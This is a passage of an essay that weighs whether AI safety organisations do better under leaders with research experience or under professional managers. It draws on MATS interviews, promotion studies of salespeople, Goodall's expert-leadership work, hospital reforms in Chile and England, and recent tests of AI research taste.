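The example leaves out Habryka's worry that a whole team might spend years on something useless. Suppose this has a one in ten chance of happening under a generalist and never happens under a researcher. Average output under the generalist then falls to 1.08N + 3, and the researcher becomes the better choice at 14 people or more. But MIRI's private research programme largely failed under a researcher, so the difference in risk may be much smaller.

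Nobody has measured any of these percentages in AI safety. The closest evidence comes from studies of expert leaders in hospitals, universities and firms. The example is mainly useful for checking arguments. Someone who says that a big research organisation needs a professional manager is assuming that the researcher's advantage shrinks as the organisation grows, and should explain why.

### Field-building groups

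Kidd conceded the point only for research organisations. He thought founders of field-building, advocacy and product start-ups did not need research skills, and that many could learn on the job. He wrote that the people who had built the best field-building groups already had field-building experience. His examples included the student groups that he and Dewi Erwan had helped to run.

By that standard, a good organiser is an expert leader of a field-building group. Habryka sees the core work differently. He told Chen that he had advised about two dozen people not to start an incubator, a programme that helps new projects start. His usual reason was that they had never produced anything valuable in the area themselves. He had seen research organisations plan to incubate good research without having done any interesting research. His model is Y Combinator, a start-up programme whose creators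 had founded companies first.

Both views seem right about some groups. Running a shared office or an introductory course takes little research taste. MATS needs more, because it chooses mentors, and each mentor gives several trainees a line of research to follow. It expected to accept 27% of the mentors who applied for its winter 2026 round, and so to turn down many research agendas.

Kidd said that MATS relies heavily on a committee of experts for these choices. A critic he called Jeremy thought the committee had got them badly wrong, and that MATS had dropped nearly all the mentors who were working on the real problem. Kidd replied that the complaint was about two mentors, and that both decisions were difficult and drew on past trainees' feedback as well as the committee's advice. Jeremy did not accept deferring to a committee as an excuse, but praised Kidd and his colleagues for defending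 their choices openly. Jeremy also called MATS the most impressively well-run organisation they had come across.

An organisation that has strong managers but relies on outsiders for research judgement can run very well, but its critics will say that it is heading in the wrong direction. A committee helps, but somebody has to pick its members, and Kidd acknowledged that this introduces some bias.

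Field-builders can also do harm without noticing. One commenter helped MIRI recruit at workshops between 2018 and 2020. The clearest effect this person had on any participant was persuading one of them to work on AI safety. A few months later, that participant left their job to help make OpenAI's models more capable. The commenter still guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm. Kidd estimated that only about 2% of MATS's former trainees work on making models more capable at the leading AI companies.

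A leader who knows the field well is more likely to see this coming, but a research career doesn't guarantee it, since MIRI had plenty of researchers at the time. A programme that selects research should probably have at least a leader with plenty of context and one respected researcher on staff who can block a decision. Other field-building groups can manage with less.

### Policy and campaign groups

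A policy institute such as GovAI offers others its judgement, much as Redwood does, so the case for a researcher as leader applies to it too, provided that the leader's research was about policy. Groups that lobby or campaign are different because most of their work is persuading people.

According to MATS Research, successful policy candidates differed from good analysts who struggled in their ability to get on with people who disagreed with them, accept partial victories and keep going through frustrating procedures. Accepting partial success is bad practice in research when it means settling for a half-proven result, but a lobbyist who gets half a bill through may be doing a very good job.

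The case for campaigners is similar. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in 2026, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argued that the groups that organise and turn up will shape what Congress does about AI. McCoy thought that rich technologists' talk of extinction would not bring hundreds of people to a protest, but that jobs, surveillance and data centres might. Someone who has spent ten years organising tenants or workers probably knows more about what brings people out than a machine learning researcher does.

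Experience with the public does not protect a campaign from serious mistakes. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, who had worked in television and video for decades, as its director of public engagement. It parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he had said that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the companies' labs. Sherman said he regretted the wording. He hardly needed a research background to avoid this, and he led only one function of the organisation, but the episode shows that a leader who attracts attention can also damage a group's reputation.

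The commentator Anton Leicht told Transformer that AI safety's strongest assets are the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could ruin both. He also fears that a movement trying to please everybody would drop extinction from its demands.

One commenter told Kidd that people who run an advocacy group need to know what they are advocating and why. A campaigner can learn this, and researchers can check the group's claims before it publishes them. It seems harder to turn a researcher who dislikes compromise into a good lobbyist. Someone with experience of government or campaigning and a sound knowledge of AI safety is usually the better choice to lead such a group.

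### When AI does more of the research

Many of the people MATS Research interviewed expected that, within two to five years, AI would reduce organisations' need for junior staff to carry out technical work and make research taste, strategic judgement and people skills more important. Most of the technical organisations expected connectors, the people who originate new lines of research, to become more valuable within two years.

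80,000 Hours expects the same trend to make organisations rely more on experienced managers who can oversee what AI produces, although the trend also seems to favour researchers as leaders. The MATS interviews suggest that the managers it describes would need technical experience too. Senior engineers got far more out of AI tools than junior ones because they noticed badly designed code, which the juniors often accepted.

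Higher productivity alone does not change the break-even point in the worked example. If AI lets everyone produce four times as much, the researcher's advantage as a leader is worth four times as much, but so is the research they give up, and the break-even point stays at 30 people. If AI also makes good judgement at the top more important, and the researcher's advantage doubles to 20 percentage points, the break-even point falls to 15. If AI instead helps the best researchers twice as much as it helps their colleagues, the break-even point rises from 30 to 60. The interviewees' forecast is compatible with either change, and if both happen, the break-even point remains 30.

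The answer would change more if a generalist could get research taste from an AI model. Models are already very good at part of it. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and human experts eight open-ended AI research problems. A separate coding agent ran the experiments each model designed, so that the test measured the model's judgement and not its programming. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The leading models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

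A generalist could therefore ask a model how to test an idea and expect good advice. But *TasteVal* gave every participant the problem to solve, so it did not test how well they choose which problems to take on, and those are a chief executive's hardest decisions.

AI models have done less well than researchers at judging what research to do. In August 2026 Anthropic published a test of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Its best model, Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as experienced researchers 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Anthropic put the figure for a human researcher at 77%. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked six models to propose research using only the literature available in 2025, and compared more than 90,000 proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals were similar to the published work in broad direction but much less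 so in specific approach. The study measured only resemblance, though, and an unusual proposal may be better than anything people published.

The Anthropic study also weakens the case for putting a researcher in charge because of their taste. Before the researchers discussed their ratings, their preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. Discussing the ratings and keeping only the confident ones raised this to 68%. The proposals all came from an AI model and may have been hard to tell apart, so researchers might agree more about real ones. Still, a chief executive who asks several researchers to debate the options may choose better than one who trusts their own taste, and a generalist can also organise such debates.

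Results like these go out of date quickly, and a model may soon judge proposals as well as a senior researcher does. An AI safety organisation would then have a problem that a drug company would not, because some of its research is about whether people can trust such models. If the chief executive can't assess that research without asking a model, someone else with real authority must be able to.

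## Do good researchers become good managers?

Skill at research is a poor guide to skill at management, but nobody has shown that good researchers manage worse than other people. An organisation that promotes its best researcher for their papers will probably get an ordinary manager. It should get a better one if it looks at how its researchers have supervised and worked with others.

### The odds that a great researcher can lead

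In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek says that most people in line for the top jobs are researchers, partly because founders usually need some standing in research before an incubator or funder will back them. Zurek accepts that some researchers lead very well, but thinks a great researcher is quite unlikely to be a great leader too. Management is probably not their main skill, and being good at research doesn't automatically make someone good at strategy.

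Great researchers are unlikely to be great leaders, but so is almost everyone else. Suppose "great" means being in the top tenth. If the two abilities are unrelated, one great researcher in ten is also a great leader, the same rate as for everyone else. The table shows how this rate changes if the abilities are related, assuming that both follow a bell curve. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, 1 means a perfect one, and a negative correlation means that better researchers tend to be worse leaders.

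| Correlation between the two abilities | Great researchers who are great leaders | Other people who are great leaders |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 3% | 11% |
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 22% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 8% |

Even with a correlation of 0.5, two-thirds of great researchers are not great leaders, although great researchers are about four times as likely as other people to be great leaders. Zurek's premise is true in every row, so we can't use it to work out which row describes AI safety. While the premise is a good reason not to choose a leader for their research record, it doesn't justify ruling researchers out.

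A board usually compares a researcher with someone who has managed people before, rather than with a random member of the public. Managing people well for ten years is better evidence of management ability than publishing ten good papers. But a researcher who has run a team well for several years has the same kind of evidence.

The size of each group also matters. Suppose the field has 3,000 researchers and 300 other people, which is roughly in line with Kairos and Constellation's estimate. Suppose also that one in ten of the researchers could lead well, compared with four in ten of the others. There would then be 300 suitable researchers and 120 suitable generalists. A board would find a good leader sooner by interviewing only generalists, but the field would lose most of its good candidates if it ruled out researchers. But many of the suitable researchers might not want the job, which could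 easily reverse the comparison.

Nobody seems to have measured the correlation between research ability and leadership ability in AI safety, and looking at current leaders could give the wrong answer. A mediocre researcher tends to get a senior post only if they are unusually good with people, while a brilliant one may get it anyway. Among senior staff, the two abilities could therefore appear negatively correlated even if they are unrelated in the population as a whole.

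### Salespeople who became managers

The best evidence on promotion comes from sales, where researchers could avoid this problem. *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2019) uses records of 38,843 sales workers at 131 American firms between 2005 and 2011, of whom 1,553 became managers. The Peter Principle began as a satirical idea that employees rise until they reach a job they can't do. Economists use the term for promoting people who excel in their current job instead of those who would manage best.

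Benson and colleagues judged managers by how individual workers' sales changed when those workers moved from one manager to another, so no manager got credit simply for inheriting a strong team. They also adjusted for monthly changes in each firm's overall sales.

A salesperson who sold twice as much as another was about a third more likely to be promoted in a given month, and the top seller in a team was almost three times as likely to be promoted as the average worker. But managers who had sold twice as much before their promotion got about 6% less in sales from each subordinate. That estimate was of borderline statistical significance, but it was slightly larger and clearer for managers who took over a team they had never belonged to.

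The weaker sellers whom firms promoted may have had other talents that made up for their lower sales. To deal with this, Benson and colleagues looked at people who became managers only because their firm happened to be promoting a lot of staff that month. Among them, the best sellers were still the worst managers. The researchers estimated that average managerial quality would have been 30% higher if firms had chosen managers purely for it.

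They also found that workers who had shared credit for sales with more colleagues tended to be better managers, yet firms were more likely to promote those who had always sold alone. This result is less certain, because it was no longer statistically significant when they compared only the borderline cases. If it also applies to research, a board should care more about whom a candidate has worked with and helped than about how many papers they wrote alone.

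Benson and colleagues list science and academia among the fields where the same problem could arise, but the effect would probably be smaller in research. The sales managers left nearly all the selling to their staff, whereas the head of a research group still has to judge research. A manager who sells badly can see from the sales totals who is selling well, but it takes more knowledge to tell which of two researchers had the better year.

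The firms may also have promoted their best salespeople deliberately, because the hope of promotion makes people sell harder, and that could outweigh the harm done by some poor managers. This justification is weaker in AI safety, where, according to Zurek, running an organisation often brings no more pay or status than doing technical research. A star researcher there may not see becoming a manager as a reward.

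Most of the field's chief executives founded their organisations and were never promoted into the role. The sales study is therefore more relevant to choosing team leads, research directors and founders' successors.

*The Peter Principle Revisited* (2009), a computer simulation of promotion rules in a pyramid-shaped organisation, gives another reason for caution. Promoting the best people worked well only if they were just as good at the next job. If ability in the new job was unrelated to ability in the old one, efficiency fell rapidly, because the organisation kept taking people out of jobs they did well. In that case, promoting people at random gave better results. Employers don't have to promote at random, since they can watch how someone treats an intern or runs a small project before deciding.

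### Bosses who know the work

Research on job satisfaction seems at first to favour expert managers. *Boss Competence and Worker Well-being* (Artz, Goodall and Oswald, 2017) reports that workers' views of their supervisor's competence were the best predictor of job satisfaction, ahead of pay. In a sample of about 27,000 from American surveys between 1979 and 1988, workers who gave their supervisor the highest of four ratings were almost a point more satisfied, on a four-point scale, than those who gave the lowest.

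One weakness of the comparison is that cheerful people may like both their jobs and their bosses. Artz and colleagues therefore followed the same workers over time. Among those who stayed in the same job at the same workplace, satisfaction still rose and fell with their opinion of their supervisor's competence, but by only about two-fifths as much as the simple comparison suggested. The researchers couldn't assign supervisors at random, and they described their results as cautious evidence.

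"Competent" could also mean good at the workers' job or good at being a boss. In a survey in 2000, about 1,600 British workers answered separate questions about each. Those who said their supervisor could definitely do the worker's job were about 0.4 points more satisfied, on a seven-point scale, than those who said the supervisor definitely couldn't. The gap was larger, at about 0.9 points, between those who said their supervisor knew the supervisor's own job very well and those who said the supervisor didn't know it at all.

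When Artz and colleagues included both answers in the same calculation, the gap for having a boss who could do the worker's job fell to less than 0.2 points, while the gap for having a boss who was good at the boss's own job stayed above 0.8. Workers apparently care more about the second. But knowing the work may help someone supervise it well, in which case the smaller figure understates its value.

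These results are about satisfaction, whereas the sales study measured output. A well-liked boss won't necessarily run a productive team. But unhappy people are more likely to leave, and losing one researcher from a team of ten is a serious setback.

The two studies also compared different levels of skill. Benson and colleagues compared good sellers with outstanding ones, while Artz and colleagues compared competent supervisors with incompetent ones. Both could be right if a manager needs to understand the work but gains little from having been the best at it. For an AI safety group, that would favour someone who has done decent research and supervises well over whoever wrote its most famous paper.

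Google's Project Oxygen fits this explanation. The company's analysts compared its highest- and lowest-rated managers and listed eight things the good ones did. Coaching people well came first, and the list also included not micromanaging staff. Technical skill came last. Most of Google's engineering managers presumably had plenty of it already, so the comparison is better evidence of how much extra expertise helps than of how a manager with none would do.

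### Scientists who run laboratories

The head of a university laboratory has a similar job to the founder of a small research nonprofit. Both usually get the post because of their research, and must then recruit and supervise staff and raise the money to pay them.

Few researchers seem to get much preparation for management. In 2018 the journal *Nature* surveyed more than 3,200 scientists, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Some hard numbers on science's leadership problems*. In CAI's *Lab leaders can make science better, improve work conditions*, a member of *Nature*'s staff told a public radio station that two-thirds of those who ran laboratories had received no training in managing staff or running a lab. But MIT Professional Education's *Values-Based Leadership* reports that the figure covered only training in the past year. If so, it is much less alarming, since someone who has run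 a lab for 20 years may have taken a course in their first year.

The picture is worse in *Profiling leadership*, a much smaller survey of biologists, where 31 research group leaders, about 94% of those who answered, said they had received no formal training to help them lead their group. *Launching an independent research laboratory in a digital era* likewise describes new laboratory heads learning to manage largely through experience, after years of preparation in research methods and scientific communication.

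Researchers' mistakes as managers can be hard on the people they supervise. About three-quarters of the more than 2,600 early-career researchers surveyed in 65 countries felt that their supervisor affected their mental health at least moderately, according to Chemistry World's *Supervisors can make or break wellbeing of early-career researchers, survey finds*.

It is less clear how much training helps. Of the laboratory heads in the *Nature* survey who had received training, five found it useful for every one who did not. But people who have given up several days for a course may be inclined to think it was worthwhile, and their staff might disagree. In *Next Generation Leaders Programme*, Kingsley-Smith, Short and colleagues (2022) evaluated an eight-month course for 26 biomedical researchers and noted that it was still unclear whether such programmes improved results for individuals or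 their organisations.

*Integration of leadership training for graduate and medical students* used a questionnaire on students' confidence in their leadership to evaluate a workshop. The median score rose slightly, from 71 to 76.6, but students who have just finished a leadership workshop may feel more confident even if they lead no better.

A randomised trial in Uganda provides better evidence, although it trained health managers, not scientists. *The effect of an intervention to promote isoniazid preventive therapy on leadership* describes management training for mid-level officials, part of a programme to get more people with HIV onto a drug that prevents tuberculosis. Managers in the districts that received the programme reported using more management techniques than managers in the other districts. Their front-line staff also thought more highly of the supervision they received, which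 is more convincing than the managers' own reports.

The trial tested the training together with the rest of the programme, so it can't show what the training would have achieved alone. But it suggests that people can learn to supervise better after they have the job. An AI safety group that promotes a researcher should probably pay for a course, but shouldn't count on a few days of teaching to turn a reluctant manager into a good one.

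### Researchers who manage in AI safety

The evidence from AI safety itself consists of a few people's accounts. In the seven-interview study of hiring, one person described operations teams whose members had no background in operations and made decisions "from a research frame". The organisation had to correct some of the teams' work and give them more training. Another interviewee said that researchers had become managers out of duty, not because the job suited them, and were using outside courses and AI tools to learn how to lead people.

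The first account is mainly a warning against giving operations jobs to people who have never done operations. The second is more relevant to leadership, but we don't know how well those researchers managed or whether anyone better was available. A researcher who takes over out of duty, because nobody else will, may still work hard at the job, but they are also more likely to leave when they get the chance, as Muehlhauser did at MIRI.

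A researcher can easily be good at managing but prefer to do research. A chief executive may know how to tell someone that their work isn't good enough, and still spend the afternoon on an interesting experiment instead. Shlegeris admits that he is keener on original intellectual work than is best for Redwood, and management training would do little to change that preference.

Some researchers find that they prefer managing. One, whose background was almost entirely in technical AI safety, machine learning and experimental physics, became co-director of the Cambridge AI Safety Hub in 2024. They nearly turned the job down and expected to return to research after a year, perhaps for a doctorate, but found that they enjoyed the day-to-day work of running an organisation more than research. A year later they were managing hiring, staff, programmes and events at an AI safety organisation with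 a budget of millions of dollars. They judged the move at least ten times as good as what they would otherwise have done.

Kidd made a similar move. In BlueDot Impact's *Why AI Safety Needs Founders*, he describes almost failing to finish his doctorate in quantum physics and later realising that he would achieve more by building an organisation than by publishing papers. MATS has grown from 15 trainees to 175, though he shares the credit with a co-director and a large staff.

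People who tried management and hated it are less likely to write about it or go on podcasts, so we can't learn from these accounts how often the move works. Neither person was a leading researcher when they made it, so their examples are encouraging for a capable researcher who likes organising people but don't test Zurek's claim about great researchers. As the former Cambridge co-director points out, though, trying such a job for a year doesn't prevent anyone from going back to research.

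### What carries over from research

Researchers can already judge whether work is good, and their staff seem to want them to do it. According to CAI, the *Nature* survey found that heads of laboratories didn't check raw data as often as they should, and that researchers would welcome such checks. A manager with no research experience could ask to see the data but might not notice what was wrong with it.

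A research record also brings credibility. Kingsley-Smith and colleagues cite theories that specialist knowledge and credibility help researchers lead well. In AI safety, the clearest benefit may be with funders and incubators, if Zurek is right that they tend to trust people who have come up through research. That trust makes it easier for a researcher to start an organisation, but doesn't help them run it.

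Researchers also have an advantage in recruiting other researchers. The employers whom MATS interviewed relied heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues, and someone who has spent years in research has more such colleagues to ask. This advantage probably doesn't extend to hiring a finance manager. There is some evidence that competent bosses put people in the right jobs. In the American data, workers who rated their supervisor as more competent were more likely to say that they got the chance to do what they did best.

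Many researchers find delegation harder because they have often succeeded by doing difficult things themselves. The sales workers who always worked alone are a discouraging precedent. Benson and colleagues quote a business writer who explained that great sellers want to prove their own ability and find it hard to let others get the attention. This could equally describe an ambitious scientist, whose career depends on being first author.

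Researchers get some practice at giving feedback when they review one another's papers, but telling an author that an experiment lacks a control is quite different from telling a colleague that they are unlikely to keep their job. Coaching came first on Google's list, and many heads of laboratories have had to learn it on the job.

Budgets and financial controls are new to most researchers as well, but they may be the easiest part to learn. Muehlhauser learned much of what he needed at MIRI from a beginner's guide. A researcher who becomes chief executive can also hire someone to look after the accounts, but can't delegate all of the difficult conversations.

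### Research managers

A researcher who might want to lead can first try part of the job by working as a research manager. At MATS, research managers support trainees who also have a mentor. *About my Job*, an account of the work there, lists among their tasks advising on whether a line of research is feasible and serves the goals of AI safety, suggesting experiments, reviewing papers, coaching people on their careers and solving practical problems.

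Research manager jobs are open to both researchers and generalists. MATS's *Research Manager*, an advertisement for posts starting in January 2027, asks for two to five years of experience in project management, research management, people management, technical research, governance or mentoring. *CBAI is hiring research managers*, published by an organisation that runs fellowships in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recommends the job to people with backgrounds in research coordination, teaching or programme management. Zurek also writes that someone can be a great research manager without being a great researcher.

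A year as a research manager at MATS should show whether a researcher enjoys other people's success, gives useful feedback and can keep a project moving without taking it over. It is only a partial test of leadership, because MATS mentors bring their own research agendas and research managers therefore get less practice at deciding what a whole organisation should work on.

The next step up is closer to running an organisation. MATS's *Senior Research Manager* role requires at least three years of management experience and two years in a technical industry, because the person leads a team of research managers and sometimes supervises trainees. The chief executive of a group with 60 staff also works mostly through other managers. A record of managing this way well gives a board far better evidence that someone can run an organisation than a list of publications does.

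*Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract* suggests that researchers take a fixed-term post as a research manager and then return to research. It argues that this could speed up their research careers, and that a few would decide to stay in management. Employers benefit too, because a failed trial wastes a few months, while a failed chief executive can drive away an organisation's staff and funders.

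Researchers may also want to become managers because their ideas need a team. *What makes for good research managers, mentors, and leaders* quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who told an audience in 1986 that "the bigger the vision, the farther into management you have to go". Somebody who wants to manage because their idea needs ten people is a more promising candidate than somebody who accepts the job as a reward or out of duty. If a board has such a person and can wait six months, it could have them manage two or three people, then ask those people how it went.

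## Do organisations do better under leaders who have practised the core work?

Universities and hospitals run by eminent specialists tend to outperform others, but perhaps only because the best institutions can attract eminent people. In Chile's public hospitals, deaths fell after a reform brought in more chief executives with management training, and the fall was about as large whether or not those executives were doctors. Studies of research organisations report more favourable results for expert leaders, but provide weaker evidence that the leaders caused those results.

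### The theory of expert leadership

Amanda Goodall, a professor of leadership at Bayes Business School in London, developed the theory of expert leadership. In *A Theory of Expert Leadership* (2012), she argued that organisations do best under people with a deep understanding of the core work, and that being a good general manager is not enough. Large American companies had been moving the other way, choosing more chief executives with business degrees and fewer with degrees in science, engineering or law, and doctors ran only about 4% of American hospitals.

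She wrote the theory as EL = f(IK, IE, LC), meaning that expert leadership depends on inherent knowledge, industry experience and leadership capabilities. Inherent knowledge combines training in the core work with high ability at it. Industry experience is time spent in the sector, and leadership capabilities include management skills and personality. The formula doesn't specify how much each factor matters or whether plenty of one can make up for a lack of another, which a board would need to know when choosing between a brilliant researcher and an experienced manager.

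Goodall considers inherent knowledge the most important ingredient. She proposes that a leader should be as good at the core work as the top 10% of people who do it. A doctor who gave up medicine early to become an administrator would not qualify.

She suggests several ways in which such a leader could help:

- **Strategy.** Someone who has spent years on the core work should be better at recognising opportunities. Goodall cites research in which chief executives with advanced science degrees spent more on research and development, while advanced training in business or law made no difference. Spending more is not the same as spending well, though.
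- **Hiring and standards.** Experts can recognise talent in their own field and may be less afraid of hiring people better than themselves. In one study she cites, school heads who had attended more selective universities hired teachers with stronger academic records.
- **Credibility.** Staff are more willing to follow someone who has done their job well.
- **Working conditions.** An expert knows how much freedom specialists need, while a manager who can't judge the work may fall back on targets and monitoring.

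Goodall also expects experts to take a longer view because they care about the work itself. Goodall's points about strategy and hiring are close to what Shlegeris says about running Redwood.

She says expert leaders must also be excellent managers, and she warns that experts can be narrow, self-absorbed and overconfident outside their own subject. A laboratory that runs simple tests would gain little from having a leading scientist in charge, and expertise may matter less in an organisation with several different products.

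### Universities and hospitals under eminent specialists

Goodall's first study compared the heads of 100 leading universities. Universities higher in a global ranking tended to have heads whose research had more citations. This is weak evidence, because a famous university can choose from famous candidates.

Goodall then followed universities over time and reported in *Highly Cited Leaders and the Performance of Research Universities* (2009) that research quality improved some years after a university appointed an accomplished scholar as its head. This evidence is more convincing because a later improvement can't have caused an earlier appointment. But a university with new money or an ambitious new board might both appoint an eminent head and hire better researchers. She also interviewed 26 university heads about how scholars might make a difference, but they are not neutral on that question.

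Her hospital study, *Physician-leaders and hospital performance* (2011), used a ranking of the top 100 American hospitals in each of three specialties: cancer, digestive disorders and heart care. Hospitals led by doctors scored eight or nine points higher on an 80-point scale. The data come from a single year, so they don't show whether the doctors arrived before or after their hospitals became good. They also cover only highly ranked hospitals.

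A gap of this size could easily appear even if doctors made no difference. Suppose 100 strong hospitals score 40 points each and 100 weaker ones score 20, whoever runs them. If the strong hospitals choose doctors more often, doctor-led hospitals will have a higher average score.

| Invented example | Run by doctors | Run by managers |
|---|---|---|
| Strong hospitals (40 points) | 60 | 40 |
| Weaker hospitals (20 points) | 20 | 80 |
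| Average score | 35 | 27 |

The hospitals run by doctors are eight points ahead, entirely because of where the doctors work.

Leaders do sort themselves this way in at least one field. Goodall reports from her own research on English football that managers who had played in the top division were more likely to manage a top club. The same problem applies to two of her other results, that great basketball players tend to become winning coaches and that former drivers make the most successful heads of Formula 1 teams. Wins are easy to count, but a leader's fame may contribute to them by attracting better players and more money.

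#### Heads of economics departments

A university department is closer in size to an AI safety group. *Leadership and the Research Productivity of University Departments* (Goodall, McDowell and Singell, 2015) followed 169 heads of economics departments at 58 American universities between 1995 and 2010. It measured how each department's share of the articles that American economics departments published in 11 selective journals changed after a new head took over.

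Departments improved more under heads whose earlier work other economists had cited often. An extra 2,900 or so citations (one standard deviation) went with a later rise of half a standard deviation in the department's output. The benefit levelled off and peaked at about 9,100 citations, but only ten heads had more than that, so the exact peak is uncertain. The number of papers a head had published did not predict improvement, and the articles the head wrote while in office could not explain the result.

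Goodall and colleagues adjusted for factors including each university's income and the department's initial output, but they caution that they haven't established causation. An eminent economist may agree to run a department only after the university promises money for new posts. The citation counts also date from 2012, so they include some citations that the heads' earlier papers received after the heads took office.

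More importantly for AI safety, this comparison was only between more and less influential researchers, so it doesn't show how a professional manager would have done.

Management also matters in university departments. Goodall and colleagues describe a study by McCormack, Propper and Smith, who interviewed 248 heads of department at 112 British universities. Departments with better management practices did better in both research and teaching, and management within the department mattered more than the work of the university's central personnel office.

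The oldest evidence comes from research teams, which are closer still to a small nonprofit. In a 1967 study of scientists that Goodall cites, the leader's technical skill was the best predictor of the researchers' creativity, ahead of the leader's ability to motivate people or keep the group on good terms, and of how much freedom the researchers had. A similar study in 1975 had the same result. This may be partly because good scientists prefer to join teams led by other good scientists.

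Eminent researchers can also help their colleagues without being in charge. Another study found that when star scientists died suddenly, their collaborators published less, after adjusting for quality. An organisation may therefore already have some of the benefits it would hope to get by making its best researcher chief executive.

### Chile's public hospitals

*Managers and Public Hospital Performance* (Muñoz and Otero, 2025) provides better evidence of causation because it studies a change in how Chile's public hospitals chose their leaders. In 2004, 99% of these hospitals' chief executives were doctors. Their superiors had wide discretion over appointments, and a strong custom reserved the job for doctors.

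A law that followed a corruption scandal in 2003 introduced open competition for senior government jobs. Hospitals adopted the new system gradually. They advertised the post, an outside recruitment firm graded the applicants, and a committee interviewed the best and shortlisted three. The official in charge chose one. The job also paid about 25% more than before.

Between 2005 and 2019, 88 of the 182 hospitals in the study switched to this system. Muñoz and Otero compared each of them with hospitals that had not yet switched, from 18 months before the change to three years after it. Death rates in the two groups moved in parallel before the change. Afterwards, the death rate in the hospitals that switched fell by about 8% relative to the others, or two fewer deaths per 1,000 patients.

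The Chilean hospitals are unlikely to have reduced their death rates by turning away the sickest patients, because patients in the public system can't choose their hospital and hospitals can't legally select patients. Deaths also did not rise at neighbouring hospitals or at home. Changes of chief executive before the reform had made no difference on average, so the improvement wasn't just the result of having someone new in the job.

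#### Doctors, managers and doctors who had studied management

The share of chief executives with management training rose from 28% to 64%. Some of the newcomers had degrees in subjects such as public administration, business or engineering, and others were doctors who had taken postgraduate courses in management. Doctors without such training were the only group whose numbers fell much.

| Chief executive under the new system | Fall in death rate |
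|---|---|
| Doctor with management training | About 9% |
| Other professional with management training | About 8% |
| Anyone without management training | About 3%, not statistically significant |

The two groups with management training had almost the same results, but the estimates are imprecise. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests the true difference could be anywhere from nine percentage points in the doctors' favour to seven in the other professionals' favour. The study is therefore good evidence that hospitals can improve under people who have never practised medicine, but much weaker evidence that practising medicine is of no use to a chief executive.

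The breakdown is also less reliable than the overall result. Chance and bureaucratic timetables had a lot to do with when a hospital switched to the new system, but officials chose which applicant to appoint. And, as Muñoz and Otero point out, people who were already good managers may have been more likely to take management courses, so the courses may not have improved anyone.

#### The part that pay played

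Muñoz and Otero found little sign that higher pay made chief executives work harder. In 13 hospitals where the same chief executive stayed on under the new terms, deaths did not fall detectably. Performance also did not improve when a 2016 amendment raised pay by about 15% for chief executives who were doctors. The new contracts included penalties for poor results, but most chief executives met their targets easily.

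Better pay probably attracted better applicants. Muñoz and Otero couldn't see who would have applied at the old salary, so they couldn't separate the effect of pay from the effect of open competition. An organisation that advertises widely but pays badly shouldn't expect the same improvement.

The reform also tested the argument about credibility. One doctor who ran a hospital said that medical staff could say to a chief executive from another profession, "You don't understand this, you can't comment". But fewer doctors left their hospitals after the reform than before. Muñoz and Otero suspect that the new managers offered them benefits such as more flexible hours, since they couldn't raise salaries. The fall in departures is an average across all the new chief executives, so those who weren't doctors may have had more trouble.

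### English hospital chief executives

Individual leaders may make little difference to a large hospital, whatever their background. *The Role of Top Managers in the Public Sector* (Janke, Propper and Sadun, 2019) examined this in the English National Health Service, where the average hospital organisation had about 4,500 employees. Governments had given hospital boards more freedom to choose and pay their directors, hoping good ones would raise standards.

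Janke and colleagues used records from 2000 to 2014 on about 1,500 directors, including chief executives. Around 450 had worked at more than one hospital, which let the researchers separate a director's influence from the hospital's. If two hospitals each improve when the same director arrives, the director probably deserves some credit.

The study found little evidence that hospital performance depended on who the director was. Depending on the measure, lasting differences between directors accounted for 1% to 9% of the variation in performance, while lasting differences between hospitals accounted for 22% to 74%. The measures were financial surplus, waiting times, the share of patients treated without an overnight stay, length of stay, infections with a resistant bacterium, and staff satisfaction.

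Chief executives' good results at one hospital mostly didn't carry over to their next one either. The estimated carry-over was between slightly below zero and 11%, depending on the measure. For pay, it was 73%, so boards consistently paid some people more without getting consistently better results from them.

These figures make one of Goodall's estimates look too high. She suggested that a leader's knowledge of and ability at the core work might explain about a fifth of an organisation's performance. In the English data, all of a director's lasting characteristics together explained less than a tenth. The settings and methods differ, but her estimate came partly from simple comparisons, which would credit eminent leaders for the performance of institutions that were already good before appointing them.

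English hospital chief executives may not have had time to do much, as they stayed for only about four years on average. Those who stayed longer had more satisfied staff, but this may be partly because boards kept the ones who were doing well. Janke and colleagues checked whether the best chief executives had gone to the most troubled hospitals, where success would be harder to repeat, and found little sign that they had.

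The English and Chilean results conflict less than they seem to. England gave the same sort of managers more freedom, while Chile recruited a different sort. About 26% of English chief executives had postgraduate training in management, close to the share of Chilean chief executives who had any management training before the reform. The English study can't show what would have happened if that share had doubled.

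The two studies also measured partly different outcomes. The Chilean reform's clear success was reducing deaths, which weren't among the English study's main measures. Both studies looked at length of stay and infections, and the Chilean reform had no significant effect on either.

### Research laboratories and firms

*Do Managers Matter?* (Choudhury, Khanna and Makridis, 2019) is the best study of leaders in research institutes. It examined 42 public laboratories in India with more than 12,500 scientific and technical staff, or about 300 each. In 1994 Raghunath Mashelkar took charge of the network. He wanted the laboratories to patent more inventions and license them to foreign companies, and he let scientists share 40% of the income.

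The incentive did little at first. Many laboratory directors, who controlled the money for equipment, feared that they would become servants of the multinationals. Mashelkar could replace a director only when a six-year contract ended or the director turned 60, so the timing of each replacement had little to do with how well the laboratory was doing.

After a director who shared Mashelkar's aims took over, foreign patent applications rose by an estimated 58% and licensing revenue by 75%, though the margins of error for both are nearly as large as the effects. Basic research did not suffer, as publications per scientist rose by 11% and citations by 22%.

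This is strong evidence that the head of a research institute matters, but not that the head should be a researcher. Both before and after the change, most directors were career scientists, and the share who had spent their whole careers in these laboratories rose from 45% to 63%. The directors who obstructed the new policy were also expert leaders.

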